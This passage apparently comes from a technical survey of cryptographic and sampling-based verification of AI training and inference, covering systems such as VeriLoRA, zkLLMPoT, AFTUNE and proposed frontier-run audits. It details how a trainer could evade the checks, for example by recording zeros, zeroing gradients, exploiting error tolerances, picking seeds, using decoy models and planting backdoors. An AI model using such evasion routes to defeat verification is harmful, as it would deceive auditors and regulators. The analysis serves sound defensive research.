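Lim and Yong also ran the protocol once on Llama-2-70B, with room for only eight tokens. The provider proved 3 random chunks out of 161, which gives a 1.9 percent chance of catching a single false chunk. Computing the answer in the integer arithmetic that the proof requires took 13.5 hours, and sealing the record and proving the chunks took another 21 minutes. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could reveal information about the weights. Selecting the chunks also requires outside randomness. When the provider's own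 commitments determined the selection, a cheating provider on GPT-2 could try for a luckier sample every 12.5 milliseconds.

### Sampling by cost

Chunks and layers differ in how much computation they contain, so the number of false ones is a poor measure of how much work a provider has skipped. FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026) samples the operations behind an answer at random, with probability proportional to a weight that reflects how much computation each one takes. The provider fixes these weights when committing to the model. If false operations make up a share s of the total weight, k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, whether that share consists of ten large operations or a thousand small ones.

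Song samples the work on the prompt and the work on the answer separately. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the answer accounts for only about 5 percent of the computation. If the samples came from a single pool, a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and falsify only that 5 percent. A third set of samples checks whether the answer's tokens were chosen by the declared rule.

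The default is 105 draws from each pool, or 315 in total. If half of a pool is false, the chance that all 105 draws miss the false half is about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song sets the margin this high because the provider derives the sample from its own commitments and can keep retrying. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the risk stays below 2⁻⁴⁰. The guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is false, so it doesn't cover a provider who skips slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent takes 2,073 draws in total.

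These proofs are slow to produce even with sampling. With an outside source of randomness and a weaker guarantee, Song needed only 153 draws for an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, but producing the proof still took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song suggests proving about 1 percent of answers.

Song's experiments also showed a way to pass local checks without doing the work. A simulated provider skipped every second layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. Multiplying any matrix by zero gives zero, so those operations passed. The provider saved 38 percent of the computation, but the operations that failed made up only about 0.01 percent of the total. Song's remedy counts an operation as false if anything it depends on, up to three levels back, is false. This raises the failing share to at least 38 percent, but each draw then requires checking more operations.

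Checking only at layer boundaries can miss other shortcuts. When Song simulated a provider that stored the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, checks at layer boundaries flagged 3.3 percent of the computation, while checks at every matrix multiplication flagged 68 percent. AFTUNE compares values only at the edges of blocks that span several layers and steps. It sets its tolerance differently, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but it might also make a trainer who secretly uses lower precision hard to detect.

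### Covering the backward pass and the optimizer

A training record is much larger than an inference record because it must also cover the gradients, the changing weights and the optimizer state. For Llama-3.1-8B, AFTUNE stores about 1 to 4 megabytes per inference request, compared with about 71 megabytes per fine-tuning example.

Trainers may also be able to use a version of Song's zero trick in the backward pass. Suppose the trainer records a gradient of zero just below the top group of layers. With simple gradient descent, the correct update for every lower group is then to leave its weights unchanged. The trainer can skip the backward pass for those groups, which is more than half of the step's computation, and only the top group's block is false. If the trainer did this for a quarter of the Llama run, 4 blocks would be false instead of 32. Seven random checks would then catch the trainer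 about 20 percent of the time instead of 87 percent. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on AFTUNE. A client could guard against it by rejecting gradients that are all zero, or by always including top blocks in the sample.

Sampling by amount of computation would also need adjusting. The optimizer's update takes very little computation compared with the matrix multiplications, so this kind of sampling would rarely select it on its own. Yet a trainer who wants to plant a backdoor could secretly change the weights at that point, without saving any computation. AFTUNE avoids this problem because every block it replays includes the update.

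Some training operations also depend on all the layers at once. Many trainers use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its total size exceeds a limit. A verifier who replays four layers can't compute the total size. The trainer would have to commit to it, and the verifier would need a separate way to check it. The update rule that Jin and colleagues describe uses only each layer's own gradient, so it doesn't cover clipping.

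### One run, one chance

A provider of a finished model answers many requests, so if it cheats on all of them, repeated audits can catch it even when each has only a small chance of doing so. Lim and Yong report a 1.9 percent chance of detection per audit for Llama-2-70B. At that rate, 37 audits would catch the provider with 50 percent probability, and 160 audits with 95 percent, as long as each audit uses its own random draw. Their method can also combine twelve requests into one proof, which cuts the proving time per request from 99 seconds to 15 on TinyLlama. But the twelve requests then share one sample and provide only one chance of detection.

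A training run happens once. The client can audit its record again and draw more blocks, as Jin and colleagues suggest, but this is equivalent to taking a larger sample the first time, and the trainer has to keep all the stored values. To find one false part among 161 with 95 percent probability, a verifier would have to check 153 of them. The 160 inference audits require more proofs, 800 at five chunks each, but these are spread over 160 answers, and the audits rely on the provider cheating in every one. A trainer who plants a backdoor has to escape detection only once, and the backdoor can then remain in the model for as long as people use it.

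## Proving only the fine-tuning stage or only the finished model

Proving every training step would catch even a single false one. This is impractical for a whole frontier run, but it may be feasible for a short fine-tuning stage at the end. The alternative is to prove only something about the finished model, such as its score on a test. Such a proof doesn't show which data and procedure produced the weights, as a proof of the steps would, because many different training histories could lead to the same score.

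### Why fine-tuning is the easier target

A frontier pretraining run takes millions of steps, while a fine-tuning run may take a thousand. If the trainer fine-tunes a published model, the verifier can also download and hash that model, so the proof can begin there.

LoRA reduces the work within each step. Its small added matrices, A and B, modify a fixed weight matrix W only through their product:

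W′ = W + BA

Suppose the frozen matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the two small trained matrices are B, with 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows. Training then changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trainer can commit to the frozen weights once and needs new weight commitments only for B and A.

Computation falls much less. Each batch still has to pass forward through all the frozen weights, and the gradient has to pass back through them. LoRA removes only the calculation of gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training.

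### VeriLoRA

VeriLoRA, also called zkLoRA, proves complete LoRA steps. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, add the small matrices to one weight matrix per layer, the value projection in the attention mechanism. For each step, the trainer proves three computations:

1. In the forward pass, sumcheck covers the matrix multiplications, and lookup tables cover functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.
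2. In the backward pass, the same tools cover the gradients. This takes extra tables because the calculation also involves derivatives, transposed matrices and products of individual entries.
3. In the update, the trainer subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from A and B.

Softmax, for example, requires exponentials of numbers from a very wide range, and a single lookup table covering that range would need about 10²⁴ entries. Because e^(a+b) equals e^a · e^b, the trainer can instead split each input into five parts, look each one up in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiply the results.

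On one Nvidia A100, proving a training step took 122 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours on one A100.

That estimate is too low for a real fine-tuning job. Liao and colleagues timed the commitments separately, and these took another 554 seconds for OPT-13B. The commitments mostly cover intermediate values, which change at every step, so including them raises the total for 1,000 steps to about nine days. Each timed step also used only one training example. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would take about six months to prove, not counting the commitments. The trainer can shorten the wait by saving the inputs to each step and proving steps in parallel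 on different GPUs, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

Sampling saves less here than in a long training run. If 10 of the 1,000 steps are false, a 99 percent chance of catching at least one still requires 368 proofs, which take about 25 hours instead of the 69 needed to prove every step.

Each of these proofs establishes that a correct step of gradient descent, on some hidden batch, leads from one committed pair of LoRA matrices to the next, on top of a committed base model. It doesn't establish where the base model came from or whether someone had already fine-tuned it. Because the base weights stay private, a verifier needs separate evidence to be sure that they belong to a particular published model. Liao and colleagues also describe no check that the batches come from a dataset fixed in advance.

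The procedure covers plain gradient descent but not AdamW, the optimizer most trainers use. Liao and colleagues also include normalization, the rescaling of numbers between parts of a layer, in their forward pass but give no procedure for proving it.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

A proof of correct arithmetic is of limited use to a client who wants to know which data the trainer used. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, tie the proof to the data as well. Before training, the trainer publishes three hashes:

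- a hash of the starting model;
- the Merkle root of the dataset, where each entry combines a training example with labels for its source, licence and preprocessing;
- a hash of a manifest, which lists the optimizer settings, the rule for drawing batches and the limits on particular kinds of data.

The batch rule has a public and a private version. In the public version, a shared seed determines which examples go into each batch, so the verifier can work out the selection. In the private version, the trainer proves that every example belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which examples were selected. This proof adds about 6 percent to the proving time.

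The limits on data work as quotas. Let eₜ be a list with a 1 for each example used at step t and a 0 for every other example, and let M be a table that assigns examples to categories. The trainer proves that

Σₜ M·eₜ ≤ γ

where the sum runs over one epoch and γ holds the maximum for each category. In the test configuration, for instance, an epoch could include at most 600 medical examples and 900 financial ones. The verifier learns that the trainer respected these limits without seeing any of the examples.

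Each step's proof includes the AdamW update and links the hash of the model before the step to the hash after it. The trainer then combines the step proofs into one. If that proof passes, the declared procedure leads from the starting model to the final one, within a permitted numerical error, using only batches that the dataset, batch rule and quotas allow. The trainer can't skip a step or continue from different weights partway through.

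Akgül and colleagues report these costs for sequences of 2,048 tokens:

| | LoRA rank 8 | LoRA rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 16.8 s | 31.2 s |
| Proving time for 1,000 steps | 4.7 h | 8.7 h |
| Time to check the final proof | 0.181 s | 0.183 s |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The row for 1,000 steps is calculated from the time per step. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity rose in the proved runs because they used fixed-point numbers and an approximate softmax. The final proof is about 4 megabytes.

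These times are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues don't name the base model or give its size. They give a batch size of 64, so each step proof should cover 64 examples. That would make the system several hundred times faster per example than VeriLoRA, even though VeriLoRA proves a simpler update. The server had up to four GPUs, which explains only a small part of the difference. Their formula for the prover's work may explain more, because it grows with the number of trainable weights and the size of the attention calculation but has no term for multiplication by the frozen weights. A proof that left out those multiplications would not establish that the gradients were correct.

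The permitted error is another concern. As written, the rule would let each new weight differ from its exact value by the sum of the rounding error and the softmax error, and the default limit for the softmax error alone is 0.003. A typical AdamW step with a learning rate of 0.0001 moves a weight by only about 0.0001, so a trainer could shift each weight about 30 times as much as honest training does. Akgül and colleagues argue that trainers can't exploit the tolerance because the proof enforces it at every step. But small permitted changes could still add up over the run, as with the tolerances used in re-execution. Their tests used cruder cheating, such as sudden jumps in the learning rate, which the proof rejected because the settings no longer matched the manifest.

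Even with a much tighter tolerance, the proof couldn't show that the labels on the training examples are correct. It only fixes them, so a trainer could label a medical record as general text and stay within the quota. The proof also takes the starting model as given, so a private base model could already contain a backdoor.

### Proving a test score

*zkLLMPoT*, the October 2026 system, replaces the history with a single evaluation. The auditor fixes a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores before the trainer commits to the weights, and reveals the test sequences afterward. The trainer then proves that

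v = L(f(S))

where S stands for the sequences, f for the declared architecture with the committed weights, L for the scoring rule and v for the score. The equation contains no training data, gradients or steps, which is why the length of the run doesn't affect the cost.

The usual score is the loss on the test sequences, but Liang and colleagues suggest others that need few changes to the proof. The auditor can compare the losses on text about two groups of people to test fairness, or measure the loss on examples of refusals to test safety. An unusually low loss on one document may be a sign that the model memorised it. The trainer can also prove an improvement over an earlier committed model, which requires evaluating both.

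On an A100, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion, which is about half the time VeriLoRA needs for a single fine-tuning step on a model of that size. Verification took less than half a second. The trainer must also commit to the weights, which would take about half an hour for 13 billion parameters but is needed only once per model.

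Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers, estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes, and added everything up. They did not time complete proofs of real models. Their times are for just 512 tokens, so the total time depends on how thoroughly the auditor wants to test the model. A test of 1,000 such sequences would take about 36 hours at 13 billion parameters if the trainer proved each one separately.

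Committing to the weights before seeing the test sequences stops the trainer from adapting the weights to them. This works only if the sequences are new to the trainer. If the auditor takes them from a public benchmark, the trainer may already have trained on all of it. The auditor also has to send the sequences to the trainer, so they can't serve as a surprise test again.

Further training can improve a model on one kind of text while making it worse on others, so an auditor who tests only the first kind will miss the damage. Liang and colleagues cite a case where further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its loss on general text from 1.19 to 1.63. A backdoor is even harder to find, because it has no effect until the input contains the attacker's trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.

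The proof would be equally valid if the trainer had stolen the weights, even though the system's name includes the term "proof of training". It does not verify the base model, any stage of fine-tuning, the data or the amount of computation. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of safety or provenance. They also prove the score for an integer copy of the model, which may differ slightly from the version customers use.

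### Proving that the weights are near the optimum

For some simple models, a proof about the result can also show something about the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in proofs of history. Training usually involves random choices, which a seed determines. A dishonest trainer can train the model many times with different seeds, pick the version that gives the answer they want, and produce a proof of that run in which every step is correct.

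To measure the effect of the seed, Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which classify cases by a weighted sum of their features, on five datasets. They compared a reference model with 1,000 others that differed only in the seed. They counted the reference model's predictions as confident if the probability was below 45 percent or above 55 percent. At least one of the 1,000 models gave the opposite answer for between 1.5 and 13.5 percent of these predictions, depending on the dataset. A lender who wanted to turn down a particular applicant might well be able to find a seed that produced a rejection.

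The remedy is to prove that the weights w are close to the best possible weights w*, which minimise the loss on the committed dataset:

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε

Nobody has to know w* to check this. For logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the bowl curves upward at least that strongly in every direction, and this gives

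‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss at w. Take a bowl with a single weight, L(w) = 0.05·(w − 3)², whose lowest point is at 3. Its gradient is 0.1·(w − 3), and λ is 0.1. At w = 3.01 the gradient is 0.001, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.01, which is exactly the distance to the lowest point. In a steeper bowl, the formula overestimates the distance, so the verifier errs on the safe side.

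The trainer therefore needs to prove only one gradient calculation, over the whole dataset. Rounding could make this gradient look smaller than it is, so the proof tracks a lower and an upper bound for every number and uses the upper bound at the end. In the tests, ε was below 0.01. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,000 models within 0.01 of the optimum for each dataset, and none changed a confident prediction. Between 10 and 16 percent of the uncertain predictions could change.

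The proof took between 13 minutes and about five hours, depending on the dataset. The system writes the computation as a Boolean circuit, and proving 1,000 epochs of training would have required a circuit about 246 times as large.

The trainer's path to the weights doesn't matter here, because the data, the loss and the penalty determine a single optimum. A trainer who started from secretly trained weights would have to end up with almost the same weights as any other trainer. Apart from the small freedom that ε allows, a backdoor would have to come from the data. The proof doesn't establish whether the committed dataset is genuine, so the trainer could still choose a dataset that gives the desired answer.

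The method depends on the loss having a single lowest point. Tan and colleagues apply it to logistic regression and support vector machines, another kind of simple classifier, and acknowledge that it does not work for neural networks. A network's loss can have many low points, and nobody can tell from a tiny gradient which one the trainer chose. LoRA doesn't help because it trains the product of two matrices, so its loss isn't bowl-shaped either. The method might still suit a trainer who freezes a large network and trains only a logistic classifier on its outputs, but someone would have to prove separately that the frozen network produced those outputs.

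### Which buyers and regulators these proofs suit

A proof of the fine-tuning history best suits a client who supplies the data and picks a published base model. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to fine-tune such a model on its loan documents. The bank knows what is in the dataset and can check the hash of the base model, so it could use a sound proof of the kind Akgül and colleagues describe to check its main concern, whether the company trained on those documents as agreed. To prevent the company from trying many seeds and picking the result it prefers, the bank could draw the seed itself once both sides have fixed the dataset and settings. A backdoor already in the published model would remain. If the bank can let others see the weights and data, the random audits of Su and colleagues require far less computation. AFTUNE avoids showing the weights to the client but needs a trusted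 execution environment.

A buyer who cares only about performance may be satisfied with a test score. A hospital that wants a model to summarise medical notes could test it on its own notes, if it is willing to show them to the trainer. If the model then runs on the trainer's servers, the trainer could pass the test with one model and serve another. The hospital therefore also needs evidence that the answers come from the committed weights, for example from a proof of inference such as FlashProve.

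Proofs of optimum vicinity would be most useful to a regulator of automated lending or insurance, where companies often use simple models and a single decision can matter a great deal to the applicant. The regulator would know that the company hadn't picked a seed to reject a particular person, but would still have to examine the data and the choice of features.

None of these proofs is enough for a regulator who needs to know how a large model was trained. A proof that fine-tuning used no protected books doesn't show a copyright authority that the base model was trained without them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the model's total training, most of which usually takes place before fine-tuning, and a valid test score doesn't show whether training reached that threshold. The parties to a treaty that limits training would have the same problem, so they would need checks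 on the pretraining run itself.

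## Designs for sampled proofs of frontier training runs

Two designs from 2026 would use sampling to check pretraining at frontier scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the trainer to produce zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen parts of a run. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes re-executing randomly chosen records on computers that the verifier accepts.

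Both designs are engineering plans that nobody has run on a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic software slows down a 7-billion-parameter model and benchmarked communication between GPUs. They calculated most other costs on paper, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million. Cankaya's paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and includes a request for experts to point out its mistakes.

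### Fixing the run in advance

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with the pretraining of dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash that combines the architecture, dataset and initial weights. The architecture part specifies one complete training step. It lists the operations in each layer, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, the seed for shuffling the data, and the messages the machines exchange. The architecture stays secret because the verifier sees only the specification's hash, while a public checking program reads the specification itself inside the proof.

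During training, a background process on the GPUs computes Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers per layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to its attention mechanism, and the attention output. The trainer publishes these roots in a chain, step by step.

Because the trainer could invent all these roots, the design adds an outside check. In the stronger version, the verifier installs passive devices called taps, which copy and hash the traffic on the cables between servers. The numbers in the trainer's record have to match the bytes that crossed the cables. In the weaker version, programmable network cards hash the traffic and sign the results. Neither version captures traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

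The trainer then proves the first training step. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one full step on them from the initial weights. The proof shows that the examples belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. It doesn't rule out that the initial weights were secretly trained beforehand, a problem that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave to a later upgrade.

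### Sampling steps and matrix entries

The verifier draws a random sample of the later steps. For each selected step, the trainer loads the saved weights, reruns the step on GPUs and passes the results to the checking program. This program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program first confirms that the trainer's numbers match the published roots, then recomputes a small share of those numbers.

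Most of the work in a step consists of matrix products. In a product C = AB, each entry is a long sum:

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢdBdⱼ

The checking program adds the terms in the same order as the GPU and rounds in the same way. To do this in a finite field, it splits every floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, which are integers. The proof therefore covers the computation the GPU performed, whereas most other systems prove the computation of an integer copy of the model. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

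At that rate, checking a whole matrix product would take far too long. One of the smaller products in a layer of the 405-billion-parameter model has about 34 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens, and checking them all would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations. With exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm would avoid most of this work. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less computation than multiplying A and B. But with floating-point rounding, the two sides can differ even if C is correct, because they add numbers in different orders.

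The design therefore checks 4,605 random entries of each product, which takes about 7 billion equations in this example. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, that chance rises to about 1 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sample only 500 entries for attention, fewer than for other operations, because each one takes more work to check. Fast attention software never writes its intermediate results to memory, so the trainer can't commit to them, and the checking program has to recompute each sampled output over the whole text. If 1 percent of the attention outputs are wrong, the sample contains none of them about 0.7 percent of the time.

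### What the estimates cover

| Item | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Deterministic software | 1.6–8.2% of the training cost |
| Computing Merkle roots during training | 0.5–1.5% of the training cost |
| Storing the weights | 810 GB per step, 81 TB per 100 steps |
| Proving one operation | 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, $12 |
| Proving one layer's forward or backward pass | 1.8 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, $60 |
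| Proving all layers of one step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $14,000 |

The first two rows account for nearly all of the estimated training overhead of 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million. For the proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of 10,000 single operations, 500 single layers, 100 chains of six layers and 10 full steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the training budget.

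This mix is much weaker than the one in the security analysis, which assumes 1,000 sampled steps. At $14,000 each, 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $14 million. If 1 percent of the steps are false, ten full-step proofs miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. The smaller checks make up for this if everything in a false step is wrong. They help much less if the trainer altered a single operation in one layer, because a check then has to sample both a false step and the altered operation within it.

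The proof costs are also based on a step of only 2,048 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight and token, so a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the published figure for Llama 3.1 405B, processes about 15.6 trillion tokens. If the run took a million steps, each step would process 15.6 million tokens. Each entry of a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so checking 4,605 entries per matrix over the whole batch would raise the price of a full-step proof from $14,000 to roughly $3 million. The verifier could instead check a random slice of the batch, but the trainer could then cheat in the other slices.

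The 81-terabyte storage estimate has a similar problem. It covers only the last 100 steps, while the main security analysis assumes that the verifier draws the sample after the run has ended. Storing the weights from a million steps would take 810 petabytes. Instead, the trainer could rebuild old steps from occasional checkpoints, or the verifier could draw a separate sample from each window of 100 steps before the trainer deletes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their security result does not automatically apply to the windowed version. The estimate also omits the optimizer state, which the trainer needs to prove an update. AdamW's two running averages, stored at 32 bits per value, would add about 324 terabytes per 100 steps.

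### The compute counter and claims about data

Before training, the trainer can also commit to limits on the run, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Each step's proof then includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

f(t) is the number of operations in step t, which the checking program calculates from the committed specification. For a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a million equal steps, f(t) is 3.8 × 10¹⁹. A trainer who had promised to stay below 10²⁵ operations could not produce a valid proof for any step after about 263,000. The counter adds almost no computation to a proof.

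The total counts only what is declared in the specification, so it doesn't change if the trainer secretly runs extra steps on the chips. The verifier has to detect those steps by comparing the number of exchanges on the network with the number of published steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that compute limits are cheap to enforce because exceeding them leaves obvious traces, and they estimate that the necessary proofs would cost $15,000 to $25,000. For example, a model with wider layers than declared has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle tree has a different shape, and opening a single initial weight would reveal the mismatch. But this assumes that the trainer committed to the model they are actually training. A trainer could commit to a smaller decoy model and prove its first step honestly. The verifier would then depend on the taps to detect that the traffic doesn't fit the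 decoy.

The trainer can make similar promises about the data, for instance that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the dataset as forbidden. The verifier opens n random examples, and the trainer proves what the classifier returns for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true share exceeds the share in the sample by more than ε is at most

e^(−2nε²)

This takes about 23,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point and a 1 percent risk of error. The result holds only for what the classifier can recognise, so forbidden material disguised well enough to fool it would pass.

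### Where the chain of proofs breaks

A proof of step t shows that the weights after the step follow from the weights before it. Proving by induction that the final weights follow from the initial ones requires a proof of every step, but the trainer proves only the sampled steps. The proofs therefore don't form the complete chain that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues conclude they do.

If the trainer swapped the weights at step 4,000, valid proofs of steps 3,000 and 7,000 would not reveal it, because the published chain of hashes fixes only the order of the roots. They also would not reveal a false total in the compute counter, since nobody proves the additions between sampled steps. For a dense model with fixed settings, the checking program could calculate the total by multiplying the step number by the compute per step. If the compute per step changes during the run, the program would need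 the intermediate additions.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the guarantee more carefully in their security appendix, which defines two conditions. The first, their goal, is that every step, layer and operation of the run is correct. The second is that the run is correct at the sampled positions, and the current protocol proves only this. They call the guarantee "detection-grade" because a single false step will probably go unsampled. Even if the trainer proved every step, the protocol would check only a sample of the entries within each one, so it could still miss small changes.

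Sampling catches a trainer only if it selects both an altered step and an altered entry within that step, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose a trainer alters 100 entries of one weight gradient in 1 percent of the steps. In the 405-billion-parameter model, a medium-sized gradient matrix has about 268 million entries, so 4,605 checks on an altered step have only about a 0.17 percent chance of finding an altered entry. After 1,000 full-step proofs, the chance of catching the trainer is still less than 2 percent. It is unknown whether so few changes could do any harm, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest useful deviation as an open question.

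### Unsolved parts

The design depends on solving thirteen open problems. One is to make attention deterministic with little slowdown. Its backward pass adds up many partial results, and fixing the order of addition slows the pass by 23 to 82 percent, with the largest slowdown for long texts. The target is below 5 percent. Large runs also split single matrix products among the GPUs in a server, which must then exchange data. With current software, the settings that make this exchange repeatable for large messages reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, and the 2 to 10 percent estimate doesn't include that loss.

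Matching network traffic with the trainer's record is also difficult, because a network tap captures gradients as an unlabelled stream of bytes. Nvidia's communication library splits arrays into pieces and sends partial sums, in a layout that depends on the library's settings and has no stable public format. Until someone defines such a format, the verifier can't tell which bytes belong to which number.

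The design also doesn't yet cover two common ways of building frontier models. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, a small router network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The trainer would have to commit to the router's choices and prove them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so the trainer would have to prove how the model produced each text and how its reward was calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can check the answer.

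They consider proving backpropagation (the calculation of gradients in the backward pass) the riskiest problem. In their summary, they state that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with at least a million parameters. As worded, this is wrong, because *zkDL* already included backpropagation in 2023, and Liao and colleagues proved the backward pass of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues also list the forward pass, backward pass and update among what existing fine-tuning proofs cover.

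The detailed version of the problem is narrower and is consistent with published work. The task is to prove backpropagation through a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Existing fine-tuning proofs use integer versions of the model. The proof by Akgül and colleagues, for example, guarantees a correct update only within tolerances for rounding and approximation. A proof whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit is still missing, and the first target is a transformer with a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol.

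In June 2026, the three researchers estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months with coordinated progress on the open problems, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding page for follow-up research, one of the three describes experiments and prototypes as future work. If the project fails, the applicant thinks the most likely reason will be that it finds only protocols that are either too expensive or open to attack.

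### Re-execution in a sealed room

Cankaya designed a system for rival states that could use existing chips and mostly off-the-shelf parts. It covers the use of AI models as well as their training, and works as follows:

1. Taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They hash it without interpreting it and send out only the hashes.
2. The trainer recomputes the hashes to make sure that the taps aren't leaking anything else. The trainer also keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, with a list of which computation each part belongs to.
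3. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The trainer sends the matching traffic, and whatever else a rerun requires, to a sealed group of computers inside the trainer's own data center.
4. This group has at least three separate computer systems from different supply chains. The trainer trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the hashes and re-executes the computation.
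5. If all of them agree, a short verdict leaves the room over a link that both sides can observe. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and the parties investigate.

A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to rerun a large model. In Cankaya's design, each trusted computer therefore sends the inputs to an ordinary AI chip and compares the chip's output with the one the trainer claimed. The chip never receives the claimed output, so a compromised chip can't just copy it.

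The rerun has to match the original exactly. Cankaya proposes that the trainer record the chip type, software versions, batch size and division of work among the chips, so that a program can imitate the original order of additions on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated such a program for inference on Qwen3-4B, without optimising its speed. The approach requires the trainer to avoid operations whose order depends on timing. Attention's backward pass normally contains such operations, so avoiding them would probably still cause much of the training slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured.

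Training is also harder to observe than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and taps around them can capture the prompts and answers. A training run may occupy a whole data center. The verifier could place taps only around the outside and treat the whole cluster as one unit, or tap the internal networks that carry gradients and checkpoints. Those networks carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it. A commenter on the paper's online version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, recommends starting with inference verification and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

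Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they become efficient enough to replace the sealed room. An example for inference uses zkLLM, a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 set aside for proofs could produce about 11,000 a day. If all of the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. The calculation doesn't apply to training because zkLLM doesn't prove backward passes.

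### What each design has to trust

| | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the traffic | The verifier's taps, or network cards from a trusted maker | Simple taps whose output the trainer can recompute |
| Check of the sampled work | The proof system, the public checking program and its rules for each chip's arithmetic | Agreement among computers with different owners and suppliers |
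| Machines that handle private data | The trainer's machines and the taps | The trainer's machines, the taps and the sealed computers |
| Physical protection | The cables and taps | The cables, the taps, the building and the sealed room |

In the zero-knowledge design, the verifier doesn't have to trust the computer that produces the proof, and the trainer never hands over weights or data for checking. The taps are the weak point for both sides. Raw training traffic passes through these devices, which the verifier owns, so the trainer has to be sure they send out only hashes. The verifier has to be sure the trainer hasn't tampered with them. The security analysis assumes that the taps are intact and don't help the trainer cheat. Using network cards instead means trusting their manufacturer, which may be unacceptable to a state that regards the manufacturer's government as a rival.

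Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust. The two sides jointly inspect only simple parts without digital logic, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fiber into two. But the trainer's secrets enter a room with the verifier's computers, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest computer could leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. The checks also fail if all the computers share the same hidden flaw. Both sides therefore need guards, inspections and shielding against signals sent by radio or through power lines.

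Both designs have to distinguish cheating from hardware errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault, when training a 405-billion-parameter model. A trainer could disguise deliberate changes as such errors, and an honest trainer could fail an audit because of one. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify a procedure.

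Neither method can check computers that the taps don't reach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the tap design that Cankaya builds on, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

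## Which claims about compute remain unverified

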